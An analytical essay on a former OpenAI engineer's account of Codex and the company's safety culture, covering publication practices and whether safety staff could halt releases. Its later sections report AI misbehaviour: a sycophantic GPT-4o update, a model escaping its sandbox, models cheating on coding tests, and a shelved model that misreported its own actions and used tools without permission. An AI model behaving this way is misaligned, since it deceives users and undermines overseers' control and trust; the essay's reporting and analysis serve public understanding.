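Some readers doubted that the rush had produced anything distinctive. One called Codex "a textbook also ran" with almost no following, and thought OpenAI should have compared approaches and released a more finished product later. Another saw little difference between Codex and what dozens of companies already sold.

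The second complaint understates how clearly the design differed from Cursor and Claude Code at the time, although Cursor soon added a similar mode. The first complaint has more merit. Codex was far ahead in Willison's October count, with 1.9 million pull requests to Claude Code's 146,000, but he cautioned that most work done with Claude Code leaves no identifiable trace on GitHub. French-Owen wrote in August that most of his engineering friends named Claude Code as the tool that had made programming more fun.

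French-Owen moved away from using Codex, which he had helped build. In August 2025 he still expected that "in the fullness of time" people would prefer to hand over whole tasks. In September he argued that Codex's design makes programmers think mostly about judging the finished result, while the design of terminal tools makes them think more about the plan. He doubted that any single way of working would suit everyone.

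By February 2026, French-Owen was planning with Claude Code, which he found quicker and better at explaining itself, and then having Codex write the code because it made far fewer mistakes. He worked mostly from the command line and only occasionally used the web version. He also tried to give Codex three or four tasks before going to bed so that he could review them in the morning. He had started delegating long jobs, as the team had predicted, but usually not through the cloud product it had built for them.

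His remark about minutes and hours was therefore out of date within seven months. He still couldn't leave agents running around the clock. They lost track of very large jobs, and some stopped after a few minutes to ask for permission. He was reluctant to let them act freely because of prompt injection. In June 2026 he reported that OpenAI's models stayed coherent through long tasks, helped by a technique called compaction. It condenses the earlier part of a job when the job no longer fits in the model's working memory.

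OpenAI has since extended the Codex name to a family of tools, including a desktop app. Codex had 1.6 million users in March 2026, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users by June, about a fifth of them doing office work such as reports and spreadsheets. More users were also running several tasks in parallel, as the original team had hoped. At OpenAI, 98% of employees used Codex agents, according to company data cited in Constantin's *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026).

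In August the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, said it had 20 million active users, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). A month earlier, though, another Chinese publication, 字母榜, had pointed out in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that OpenAI was now counting Codex together with ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, and had not defined an "active" user. OpenAI had also encouraged people to use both products by temporarily lifting some of its limits.

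The cloud agent that French-Owen worked on has grown more modestly. The tracking site Amplifying estimates that it opened about 28,600 public pull requests per weekday between May and October 2026, a little more than twice the daily rate in its first 53 days. Claude Code opened about 93,700. The comparison understates OpenAI's share because the Codex estimate covers only the cloud service. It excludes work done from the command line, where French-Owen now does most of his own.

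## The safety work he saw

French-Owen writes that safety at OpenAI is "more of a thing than you might guess" if you read a lot of Zvi or LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly newsletter on AI that often criticises OpenAI. LessWrong is a forum whose members were discussing how AI might wipe out humanity years before OpenAI existed. French-Owen reports that many people at the company were developing safety systems. Some people studied the theoretical risks, he adds, but the practical ones got more attention. He says OpenAI should publish more of its safety work.

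French-Owen says roughly how many people worked on safety, and more clearly which risks they worked on, but he doesn't say whether any of them could delay or change a release. A company can employ many safety staff and still overrule them, and his paragraph doesn't rule that out. NDTV overlooked this when it reported that he had refuted charges of carelessness.

### How many people, and who had left

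French-Owen gives no figure for his "large number". Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems team, said on leaving in November 2024 that it had more than 80 people. The company then had somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000 employees, so the team was about 3% to 8% of the staff. Other teams probably did some safety work too. Eighty people is a large team for a research field this small, though not for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

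One Hacker News reader called the remark "borderline intentionally misleading", because the people who had led OpenAI's various safety teams had left or been fired. The best known was Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024, the month French-Owen arrived. Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. He wrote on Twitter that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. At the time, OpenAI's exit papers could still put a critic's equity at risk. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic.

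Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, left in November 2024 after four years. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He was criticizing the industry's race as much as OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had also left, joining Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, but he said OpenAI's leaders had supported such work.

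In a footnote, French-Owen attributes about 70% of leaders' departures to how much their jobs had changed as the company grew. He doesn't say how he arrived at the figure. It covers leaders in general, so even if it's right, the remaining 30% could include every safety leader who quit in protest. Growth may well explain why someone who enjoyed running a small team would leave a large company, but it doesn't explain the departure of Leike, who gave other reasons.

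### Practical and theoretical risks

The main objection on Hacker News came from a commenter who said the paragraph "doesn't make any sense". The commenter pointed out that regular readers of Mowshowitz and LessWrong worry mainly about an intelligence explosion that people fail to control. French-Owen says this was not OpenAI's focus, so those readers had guessed correctly. The commenter also quoted an old blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

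The commenter is right about what these readers fear, but they could have held two separate beliefs about OpenAI. French-Owen's account is evidence against the belief that the company hardly bothers with safety at all. It largely matches the belief that the company neglects the danger of losing control of its own systems.

Mowshowitz read it in much the same way. In *AI #125* (2025), his newsletter for that week, he quoted the whole paragraph and said it was great to hear that this was French-Owen's impression. He could believe that OpenAI did a lot of unpublished safety work, but he couldn't judge work he hadn't seen, and he thought keeping it private might reduce its value. He ended by saying that "their safety focus is not my safety focus". This was a mild response from one of the two critics named in the essay, but it didn't resolve the disagreement about priorities.

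French-Owen's labels cause some of the trouble. His practical risks range from hate speech to bio-weapons, which could kill a great many people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, groups risks differently. The April 2025 version, from near the end of his time there, tracks three areas in which a model could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve AI. It therefore groups bio-weapons with AI self-improvement, the closest it comes to an intelligence explosion, and does not track hate speech.

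By then OpenAI was also seriously studying biological risk, so the work French-Owen calls "practical" was not minor. In July 2024 the company announced a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which he compares to the early OpenAI, to test how much its GPT-4o model could help people with biological lab work.

He never defines the two groups. His practical risks mostly involve people misusing a model or being harmed through it, while his theoretical ones involve the model itself getting out of control. The distinction is reasonable, but calling the second group "theoretical" assumes that such behavior wasn't happening yet.

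An episode from his last months at OpenAI shows how easily the groups overlap. In spring 2025 the company had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a LessWrong post whose author admits to writing it furiously in one afternoon, attributes the flattery to training on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The author also thinks the model was a major driver of delusions and suicides among users, even after OpenAI withdrew the update. Self-harm is on French-Owen's list of practical risks. Yet if the post is right about the cause, the model had learned to win approval instead of helping people, and alignment researchers fear the same kind of mistake in far more capable systems.

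Codex, the product he worked on, fits his description of the company's priorities. On the day it launched, OpenAI published an addendum to the o3 system card, its report on that model's risks and tests. The addendum dealt largely with prompt injection and with people asking the agent to write malicious software. French-Owen recounts the seven-week sprint to build Codex in some detail but never mentions a safety review, which would have been the part of OpenAI's safety work he was best placed to describe.

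### Why so much went unpublished

The complaint about publication led to a discussion on LessWrong, where Rauno Arike quoted the paragraph and asked whether OpenAI was held back by a fear of helping competitors or by the time it takes to write a paper. Arike thought that a company could release most safety research without revealing how its models worked, as Anthropic had shown, and that doing so would improve OpenAI's reputation, at least among people like LessWrong's readers.

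Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the most informative reply. He wrote that the company did publish most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The unpublished work was usually more practical, he said, and "there just isn't that much xrisk stuff, period." This supports French-Owen's account of the company's focus, though Gao was blunter. It also means that LessWrong's readers would have found little in OpenAI's unpublished research about the risks they care about most.

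Gao attributed the gap to what OpenAI rewards. He thought the company valued doing things in the real world over academic papers, so people got credit for safety measures that went into products. It also encouraged safety research that made models more capable. Colleagues were confused when Gao suggested that safety work might be better if it didn't make models more capable.

Other people in the discussion could only guess why the work hadn't been published. One compared some of it to samples of malicious software, which a security laboratory has good reason not to hand out. Another pointed out that a company that had stopped its models from cheating on programming tests would gain by keeping the method from its rivals. Someone else thought it was simply a lot of work to write things up properly. The comparison with malicious software best fits the practical risks French-Owen described, because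 a detailed paper on how a model nearly helped someone make a bio-weapon could do harm, whereas a paper on power-seeking usually wouldn't.

Gao said he had never met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Adler replied that he had, on several projects at OpenAI. Gao then conceded that his experience was probably unusual, because people he trusted had told him that OpenAI had blocked others. He also expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment work he considered important. Gao still worked at OpenAI and Adler had left as a critic, so they had opposite incentives, but their accounts were compatible by the end.

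*On closed-door AI safety research*, a later LessWrong post, adds some anonymous testimony. A former OpenAI policy researcher told its author that getting permission to publish had become harder over the years, especially for work that raised a problem without a solution. Another former employee said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. The post also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind was holding back some research for six months, and a researcher at Anthropic who described staff there as "generally very free to publish things", although they weighed the effort it took. The post draws on only a handful of conversations, and its author calls parts of it speculative, but it suggests that the problem went beyond OpenAI and was probably worse at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

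In March 2025, while French-Owen still worked there, OpenAI set out its general approach to safety in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*. It had recently revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, disputed several of the assumptions behind the approach but found the company's recent openness "extremely helpful and refreshing". OpenAI was fairly open about its principles, but French-Owen's complaint was about the publication of the safety work itself.

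OpenAI has published much more since he left, and it now runs a blog about its alignment research. In one post, OpenAI describes a way to find misbehaviour that tests have missed. When a model fails someone, their reaction often shows it, though they may not notice the failure themselves. OpenAI has reasoning models read conversations for such reactions and work out what the model in the conversation did.

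In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. In October, it described how it detects misalignment in its most advanced models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards at each stage, from research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to use by staff and then by the public. It also includes a section on disclosing incidents.

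These publications provide much of what French-Owen asked for, and several deal directly with the risks he had called theoretical. Outsiders still can't tell whether most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished, because they don't know how much there is. Not all of the publications reflect a greater willingness to publish, since OpenAI presented the Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

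OpenAI disclosed problems with an unreleased model that its staff had been using. An employee who posts as roon saw it as a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system for more testing, even though this somewhat slowed its progress. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosure but wrote that "the bad news is that OpenAI doing this was good news."

### Whether safety staff could stop a release

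French-Owen did not address this question, the one Leike's complaint bears on most directly. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the formal answer for his time at OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended what safeguards a model needed, but OpenAI's leadership decided whether to accept the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversaw the decision. If a model reached the framework's "High" level of dangerous capability, the company was not to release it until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

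The April 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That month, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months in the past. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Short tests can still be good, especially if a company has automated much of the work, but they leave less time to find a problem and argue for a delay.

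The flattering GPT-4o update is a better test than any rule, because people raised doubts before it launched. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its other tests and a trial with users looked good, so it launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The doubts were vague, and nobody had claimed that the model was dangerous. Still, in the best-documented case from French-Owen's year, OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to its testers' misgivings.

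A few days before French-Owen published the essay, Altman postponed OpenAI's first openly downloadable model in years to allow more safety tests, explaining that the company could not take the model back once it was released. Mowshowitz called this "excellent and responsible behavior". Because Altman announced the delay himself, it shows that safety concerns could lead executives to postpone a release, but not whether safety staff could have insisted on it.

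Much stronger evidence came in August 2026. OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Under a new rule described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test. At least for training, the rule gave safety staff a duty to stop work, whereas the older framework had let them advise.

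OpenAI also said it was rewriting its safety framework. Most of the old text dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still "theoretical scenarios rather than present realities", as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) put it. Thirteen months before that article, French-Owen had also used the word "theoretical" for the risks that got less attention. The Axios article also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work but not stopping.

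OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning training run. The same day, the company confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

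According to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, at most a few weeks before the model's planned launch in ChatGPT and Codex. Saachi Jain, who by then led safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

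Safety staff could evidently get a release cancelled in September 2026. That is little evidence of what they could have done in 2024 or 2025, when the models were weaker and OpenAI had not yet had a summer of incidents. The reasons for the cancellation fit neither of French-Owen's lists well. A model's dishonesty about its own actions is not among his practical risks, and using tools without permission does not amount to seeking power, though it is much closer to that than to hate speech.
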